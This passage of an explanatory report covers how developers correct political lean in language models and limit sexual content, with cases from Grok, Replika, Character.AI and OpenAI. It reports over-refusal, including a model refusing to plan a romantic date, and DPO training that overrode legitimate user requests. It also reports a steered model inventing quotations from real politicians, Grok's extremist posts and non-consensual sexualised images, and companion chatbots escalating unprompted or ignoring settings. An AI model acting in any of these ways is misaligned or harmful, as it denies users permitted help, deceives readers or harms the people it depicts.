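Maiya and colleagues report that only a deliberately malicious character noticeably reduced the models' abilities, but their results suggest that other characters can also weaken resistance to common falsehoods, which TruthfulQA measures. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on that test fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character meant to tell hard truths, and to 47.4% with the loving one. Llama's score also fell slightly, while Gemma's rose.

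### Learning from pairs of answers

Maiya and colleagues' first stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution of RLHF gives the reward that a model's probabilities imply:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + β × log Z

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining gap depends only on how much more probability the better answer has gained than the worse one. DPO adjusts the model to minimise

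−log σ(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer)

where σ is the logistic curve that relates reward gaps to raters' choices. The loss falls as the gap widens.

Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, trained five small models with DPO to resist slanted requests. The models summarised transcripts of 100 videos of congressional proceedings. Some requests were neutral, while others used loaded liberal or conservative language. A larger model scored the summaries for neutrality from 1 (extreme bias) to 5. The researchers also tried a written instruction instead of training.

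| Model | Neutral request | Slanted request | Slanted request after DPO | Slanted request with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.37 | 4.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.08 | 4.30 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 4.29 | 3.85 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 4.08 | 3.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 3.08 | 4.86 |

DPO restored most or all of the lost neutrality in four models but only half of it in Qwen3.5-9B. The training taught the models to override the user. Someone who wants a conservative summary for a campaign newsletter has made a legitimate request, and a neutral summary doesn't fulfil it, but would still be scored as a success in the table.

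A developer can avoid this problem by rewarding equal treatment of the two sides. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, and it wrote a long list of harms. When they made the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular practices and movements. Either answer might be defensible alone, and the bias appears only when a reader compares them.

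Phan and colleagues measured whether a model used a similar tone and framing for both sides, and whether it gave both sides real help. A model can score well on the first measure by hedging everything, which helps neither side, and on the second by writing manipulative propaganda for anyone who asks. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-14B on both measures together, with about 500 prompts for each. For the tone and framing prompts, a judging model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest score to answers midway between them. The researchers then multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer scored low.

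Training raised the Qwen model's consistency of tone from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3% on the same measures, and no leading model in the comparison beat the trained Qwen model on either. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 scored the results, so the improvement does not depend on a single judge.

The method defines balance as the midpoint between left-leaning and right-leaning examples written by a language model, so that midpoint would be off-centre if one side's examples were milder. Training also made the model's own policy preferences more centrist, which Phan and colleagues had not intended. They point out that the midpoint on an issue may not be what most people want.

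### Instructions and internal steering

A system prompt costs much less than training, and a company can change it in an afternoon. The system prompt in the table's last column told the model to identify the policy, list the arguments on each side, set aside the request's ideological framing and commit to neutrality. It raised the average score on slanted requests from 1.72 to 4.16, slightly above DPO's 3.98.

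Anthropic puts its principles of even-handedness in Claude's system prompt and describes the effect as substantial but not foolproof. Phan and colleagues found that these instructions made Claude's tone more consistent but its answers less helpful, by about the same amount. Instructions are also easy to override. When Maiya and colleagues gave models a character through a system prompt and then told them to stop role-playing, the models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Outside developers who use a model through its API also don't have to keep the company's instructions.

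Steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used the direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's internal state that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Tam shifted the state along this direction by 15% to 30% of the state's size while the model continued 150 text openings. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of insurance for every American when steered left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

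The steered model also invented evidence. It attributed the "nightmare" line to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, along with a specific figure for the tax increase. Tam could not trace the statement to him. Steering to the left produced similar inventions, including a quotation attributed to Barack Obama. A partisan direction learned from politicians' tweets apparently encodes their names and habits of speech as well as their opinions.

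To correct a lean, a developer would remove the partisan component instead of amplifying it. Tam tried this too, with mixed results. The model continued an opening about Bernie Sanders with a plain description of his career, but it still continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care" and still gave a left-leaning answer to an opening about repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread across the whole model or involve more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

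Steering a model with directions taken from English text can also make many of its answers in other languages unusable. Gurgurov and colleagues steered the same Llama model this way, changing a quarter of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. In English, the model's position on the Political Compass moved as intended under all 11 wordings, and almost every answer remained usable. But the number of unusable answers out of 62 rose from 0.6 to 32.8 when the model was steered left in Turkish, and from 2.9 to 25.6 when it was steered right in Romanian.

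### How companies test themselves

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting an opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
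- refusing without good reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes, emails and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased without exceeding the estimate.

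Charged liberal questions pulled the models furthest from objectivity, but in the audit of sycophancy, models shifted much more for conservative questioners than for liberal ones. Both results are possible if models start out left of centre. A conservative questioner could then move the model a long way towards the centre, making its answer more balanced, while a liberal questioner moves it slightly further left.

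Anthropic released its own test a month later. It contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays in favour of each party's health policy. A pair fails if, for example, the model defends one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
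| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic chose the questions, defined fairness and supplied the grader, Claude, so the test may be biased in Claude's favour. Claude is unlikely to have simply favoured itself, since its grades put two rivals slightly ahead. GPT-5 also graded a sample for Anthropic and agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they share a mistaken idea of where the centre is. The test also rewards much the same behaviour that Claude's training and system prompt encourage, and Claude had its prompt during the test while GPT-5 did not.

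Llama 4's result depends heavily on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed more about Llama 4 than about any other model. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one of them, while polite and neutral, did not do what the user had asked.

Meta's own figures for Llama 4 were much better. When it released the model in April 2025, Meta said that leading language models had historically leaned left because of the text available on the internet, and that it wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that refusals on debated topics had fallen from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2%, and that strongly slanted answers were half as common. In Anthropic's test seven months later, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, the most of any model. The two companies used different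 questions, so both figures could be right.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the new model's test results, Anthropic reported that the model handled prompts about bias much as earlier models had. Outsiders have also run Anthropic's public test. Phan and colleagues recorded 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. The gap between Grok 4.3 and the earlier Grok 4 could come from a change in the model or from differences in how the two groups ran the test.

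Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 look almost equally even-handed on Anthropic's paired test, but in the Washington Post's test GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments far more often than Gemini did. Most of Anthropic's requests tell the model which side to argue or what to analyse, so a model can pass by serving both sides well. The Post asked for an answer without assigning a side. A company could therefore do well on the paired test while leaving much of its model's default lean in place.

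Developers can check a model's political lean against users' judgements, which no developer controls. Andrew Hall, whose team had Americans rate the slant of models' answers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models to them. Users' ratings would reveal a lean that a model shares with its grader, but adjusting to them would also reward the model for telling people what they consider fair.

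### Overcorrection

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for popes and America's founders had similar results. Google quickly stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

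Image generators had tended to show a narrow range of people when a request left the details open. Google's correction for this went wrong because the model applied it regardless of context. A rule to give both sides can fail in the same way, as when a user asks whether slavery is wrong and gets a summary of the debate instead of a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues asked four models about statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time.

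In July 2025, Grok failed in the other political direction. In replies to users on X, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, its developer, xAI, had added an instruction to the system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted the posts and removed the instruction.

xAI blamed Grok's behavior on a change to code outside the language model. The change had been live for 16 hours and had restored outdated instructions to be unafraid of offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. According to the persona account, an instruction to be blunt and politically incorrect describes only a small part of a character, and the model filled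 in the rest from people who describe themselves that way online.

These explanations are largely compatible. The instructions seem to have triggered the behaviour, since it followed a change to them and xAI stopped it by reversing that change. But none of the published instructions mentioned Hitler, so that content must have come from either the posts Grok was answering or its training. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because xAI did not release the full inputs behind the posts. The practical lesson for a developer who wants to move a model to the right is to specify the positions and manner it should adopt, because specifying only an attitude leaves too much to the model.

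### The American rules on "woke AI"

Two weeks after Grok's posts, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Without naming Google, it cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

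Because the rule says "intentionally", a literal reading allows a company to leave an accidental lean alone, and most known causes of the lean are unintended. A company that deliberately trains its model towards the centre, however, might have to show that its idea of the centre is not itself a partisan judgement. The order also permits a slant that the developer discloses, which resembles the transparency that Fisher and colleagues include among their approximations.

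The order governs only what the government buys, which makes it easier to defend in court than a rule on what companies may offer the public. Fisher and colleagues note that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so a law requiring all chatbots to be neutral might be unconstitutional.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors have to supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance does not set a pass mark on any particular test, so a company's own evaluations are an obvious way to show compliance. Fortune linked the timing of Anthropic's test to the administration's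 campaign.

In June 2026, the Washington Post found that nearly all the leading models still gave left-leaning answers despite the rules. This does not show that the companies broke the rules, because the Post did not test the versions that agencies buy, and an unintended lean may not count as a violation.

### How far a correction carries

A correction may change a model's behaviour only in situations that resemble those used to train it. This risk is particularly relevant to political corrections because developers train and test them mostly on short, openly political requests in English about American issues.

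Phan and colleagues' training raised Qwen3-14B's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%, although the test prompts are worded very differently from the training prompts. This shows that the correction carries over to new wording. However, both sets consist of single requests that name a political subject, so the result doesn't show whether the correction carries over to new situations.

A lean could survive in long conversations where the user's politics emerge gradually, or in work that does not look political. For example, an assistant that prepares a daily news summary chooses which stories to include and which experts to quote. It could consistently favour one side in those choices and still write equally good essays on both sides of voter ID. A developer could test for this by training a model on paired essays, having it compile several months of news summaries, and comparing its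 choices with those of a copy without that training.

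## How developers limit sexual content

To limit sexual content, a developer has to decide how much to allow, which users may have it, and whether the model may ever bring it up. Most available tools deal with the first two decisions. A rule about which requests to refuse does not by itself stop a model from raising the subject when the user hasn't asked for it.

| Layer | Effect on content the user requests | Effect on content the model introduces |
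|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | Makes it rarer and less fluent | Makes it rarer |
| Training the model to decline | Blocks most of it | Little direct effect |
| Training the model to keep scenes non-explicit | Tones it down | Limits escalation |
| Classifier on the user's message | Blocks it | None if the message is innocent |
| Classifier on the model's reply | Blocks it | Blocks it |
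| Settings for business customers | Allow it or forbid it | Forbid it, or cause it |
| Age checks | Limit it to adults | Protect only the users they identify as minors |

### Filtering the training text

A model is unlikely to produce sexual content if it was trained on none, so a developer can remove sexual pages from the data before training. The easiest way is to use a list of words. For C4, a cleaned-up collection of pages from Common Crawl, Google dropped every page that contained any word on a list originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

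*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest was presumably hateful or obscene text that the list was also meant to catch, but other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

The word "sex" is on the list, so the filter removes pages about same-sex marriage, and it would also remove advice on how a transgender person can change the sex on a passport. It was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnic group. The researchers read a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian". They judged 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the sample was material that the filter was meant to remove.

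The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged some longer pages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers warn that a model trained on the remaining text will work less well for the people whose writing is missing, and advise against using word lists to filter text at all.

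A language model that reads the whole page, such as the one Mendu and colleagues used, can tell sex education from pornography better than a word list can. Even with a perfect filter, the developer would face a hard choice about romance novels, since many contain a sex scene. If the developer removes them all, the model being trained will learn less about how people write about love and may be worse at recognising an unwanted advance.

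### Training the model to decline

In post-training, developers train the model on requests for explicit content paired with good responses, such as a polite refusal or a love scene that ends before it becomes explicit.

Training on refusals mostly changes the model's answers to similar messages. In RLHF, the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so training a model to refuse requests for erotica does not directly penalize flirting with a user who has just described a bad day at work. A model that learns to decline erotica could still become more reserved in general. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 seldom gave sexual replies to non-sexual messages, but the study did not establish which part of their training was responsible.

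To train directly against sexual forwardness, a developer would need ordinary conversations in which the user never mentions sex and longer ones in which the user has said no, and would penalise any sexual reply. Training a model to keep scenes non-explicit also helps, because it limits what the model writes no matter who started the scene, but it would not stop the model from introducing an unwanted kiss.

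*Technically Love* describes earlier tests in which companion chatbots said they opposed an act during intimate roleplay but then went along with it.

Strict refusals also block legitimate requests. In Lai's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused even to plan a romantic date, so it would have been little use to a novelist whose characters fall in love. A model that treats any mention of sex as a request for pornography will also refuse a teenager who asks how contraception works, and the teenager may then get the answer from a worse source.

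### Classifiers on messages and replies

A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a piece of text is sexual. Developers can run it on the language model's replies before the user sees them, which can block sexual content whether or not the user asked for it. In a product that allows no sexual content, this is the most direct protection against unprompted sexual advances. A classifier that checks only the user's messages cannot stop an advance that the user did nothing to invite. If the product allows some sexual content, the classifier also has to process the conversation to estimate whether the user wanted it.

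Because sexual replies are rare in a general assistant, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless replies than sexual ones. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 replies are sexual, and the classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of harmless replies. It blocks 475 sexual replies and 995 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked replies are harmless. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive so that it blocks fewer harmless replies, but it will then miss more sexual ones.

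Users notice a classifier more than they notice training because it cuts off or deletes replies. One Reddit user quoted in *Technically Love* had been able to roleplay sex with an AI companion the month before but could no longer kiss her neck. Sometimes the filter even deleted descriptions of the characters walking to the bedroom. The user asked whether the company had strengthened the filter, which suggests that it had not announced a change.

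Developers also use tools to detect child sexual abuse material, which is unacceptable in any context. OpenAI released a new detection tool in November 2026, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

### Settings for business customers

Many businesses build products on another company's model and can change some of the model's defaults. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's own rules take priority over the business customer's instructions, which take priority over the user's. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version prohibited outright only sexual content involving minors. Erotica counted as "sensitive", and the model could write it in appropriate contexts. A site for erotic fiction and a homework app could therefore get different behaviour from the same model.

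Such settings can also make a model sexually forward, as when a business tells it to play a flirtatious character. Refusal training and classifiers on the user's messages are unlikely to stop this.

### Age checks

A company can ask users to prove their age with an identity document or a photograph of their face, or it can estimate their age from how they use the product. The company then uses the result to choose which version of the product each user gets, but this doesn't protect adults from unwanted sexual advances by the model.

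While OpenAI was planning to allow erotica, its age estimates were wrong more than 10% of the time, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. If a service with 900 adults and 100 teenagers misjudged 10% of each group, it would let ten teenagers into the adult version and shut 90 adults out. The company could admit fewer teenagers by treating every doubtful case as a minor, but more adults would then have to prove their age by giving an identity document to a company that may also store their sexual conversations.

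In December 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec with rules for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). A stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers followed in August 2026. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI tries to enrol young users automatically. According to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026), this version has tighter limits on explicit sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. The rule about feelings is unusual because it covers something the model might do unprompted.

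Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested the promised protections and found that they were not working as described.

### Replika's sudden change

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection agency ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of a proper age check. That month, Luka also blocked erotic roleplay with its chatbots without warning users. Chatbots that had sent affectionate messages for years began to change the subject.

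Many users described the change as the loss of a partner, and moderators of Replika's main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the earlier version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February. Luka could have avoided much of the distress by restricting only new users from the start, since they had no romantic companion to lose. Italy's agency fined the company €5 million in 2025.

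*Technically Love* found the same kind of reaction on a larger scale in 3,292 Reddit posts written between 2017 and August 2025. Users described software updates as breakups and tighter filters as rejection. About a quarter of the posts (847) were about platforms' rules and filters, compared with 200 that mainly described a happy relationship. Some users paid for a subscription hoping to get the old intimacy back, and were disappointed. Others switched platforms, but few gave up on AI companions altogether.

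The researchers began their search with terms such as "breakup" and "deleted my Replika", which likely skewed the sample towards people who already discussed the software as a relationship. Five forums about Replika and Character.AI supplied 94% of the posts.

The odds that a post was about rules and filters rose by 36% a year, while the odds that it was about risky or unwanted chatbot behaviour fell by 41% a year. Filters may have reduced unwanted advances, but each post counted towards only one subject, so a surge of complaints about filters would lower the share of every other complaint even if advances were as common as before.

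The researchers recommend that companies tell users of intimate chatbots about moderation changes in advance and explain the reasons, because a user who gets no explanation may think a new filter means the chatbot's feelings toward them have changed. They do not conclude that companies should stop moderating these chatbots.

### What the companies allow

Anthropic probably has the strictest written rule among the large American developers. Its usage policy, revised in September 2025, bans explicit depictions of sex, content about sexual fetishes and erotic chat. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and lets business customers change many of Claude's defaults within the limits of that policy. Child sexual abuse material is among the few things that Claude must never produce for anyone. Under the constitution, Claude should also not encourage people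 to rely on it when this is against their interests, which applies to non-sexual companions as well as erotic ones.

xAI allows much more. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious character in the style of Japanese animation. Ani has a score for how much she likes the user, and a high enough score unlocks more revealing clothes. Her forwardness is therefore part of the product's design.

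In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not descriptions of sexual acts. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

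### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI's rules have changed direction more than once. Fortune reported that OpenAI called its February 2025 relaxation of the Model Spec a move away from "AI paternalism". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults".

December passed without the new mode. On OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that the written policy allowed adult content but the model refused to write it. When the user asked about the plan, ChatGPT replied that explicit content would never return. A model's statement about its maker's plans is weak evidence, but the reported gap between policy and behaviour is plausible. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that the company's released models did not yet fully follow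 it.

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped the plan. Axios gives two main reasons. Errors in estimating users' ages might have given minors access, and investors were alarmed by what happened when xAI's Grok produced sexual images. Staff had also raised concerns about safety measures. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, thought that OpenAI had chosen to focus on software for work and did not want attention from regulators. OpenAI did not respond to Axios.

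OpenAI has not clearly abandoned the idea of an adult mode for ChatGPT. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, a column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, described the mode as still under study, with no launch date and the existing restrictions in force. In October, OpenAI introduced a Model Spec reorganised around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar overall.

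### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

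Users had asked Grok for these images, so the sexual content was requested, but the women in the photographs had not agreed to it. Rules based only on what the user wants do not cover this kind of harm. A request to change someone's clothes may look innocent, and a photograph does not show whether the person in it would consent. The safest rule is to refuse such edits for every real person, even though this also stops people from editing pictures of themselves.

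xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic images of real people and the sexualisation of children, so the failure was one of enforcement. X first limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. It then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. According to Axios, users could still create non-consensual sexualised images after xAI had issued a safety patch.

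### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused her son. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that other families also sued and that the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. Because the cases were settled, no court ruled on whether the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries.

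Character.AI already filtered sexual content, but in October 2025 it announced that it would also end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new system for checking ages (Nolan, 2025). About 10% of its users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said it had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If open-ended chat harms teenagers even under those conditions, a better sexual content filter would not have solved the problem.

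Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warns that young people could still come across unsuitable content because anyone can create a chatbot on the platform.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré reports that its revenue also didn't cover the cost of running its models. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that a companion business cannot survive without teenagers or explicit content.

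Users' conversations were then among the assets the company put up for sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the initial agreement did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay a further $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property.

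Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' chats will move with the platform. These could include chats by teenagers who registered with a false age, and perhaps chats that people wrote before they turned 18. The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

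### Adults' freedom and the risk of dependence

Supporters of adult modes argue that erotic writing is legal and that adults can decide for themselves. Some users have few alternatives, like the disabled and bereaved people who persuaded Replika's founder to allow romance. Bans by large companies may also just move demand elsewhere. Follows expects smaller, less cautious companies to take over the market, and users in *Technically Love* recommended less restricted platforms to one another. But a large company that offers erotica also puts it in front of many people who would never have looked for it.

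Supporters of restrictions argue that age checks are unreliable and that many people are affected. About one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to a survey by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute cited by Axios. *Technically Love* reports that some users become dependent on their chatbot companions, describing compulsive use and asking one another how to stop.

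Much of the disagreement depends on whether sexual content causes this dependence. A companion that never mentions sex can still tell users every night that it loves them, and they may find it just as hard to leave. If affection is the main cause, a ban on erotica restricts adults without protecting them much, and a rule against companions claiming to have feelings would help more. Elgan argues that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers proves OpenAI knows how to make its product less harmful and chooses not to for adults. This argument goes too far for explicit content, since adults can reasonably want things that are unsuitable for a 13-year-old, but it is stronger for claims of affection, which could mislead adults too.

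A default for sexual forwardness should be easier to agree on. If a model never raises the subject first and stops as soon as the user declines, an adult who wants erotica only has to ask for it. Companions sold as romantic partners are more difficult, since users also complain about characters that never take the initiative. A company could add a setting that lets the companion make the first move, and leave it off until an adult user turns it on. Users could later turn it off again, provided the chatbot followed the setting, which Replika's often did not.
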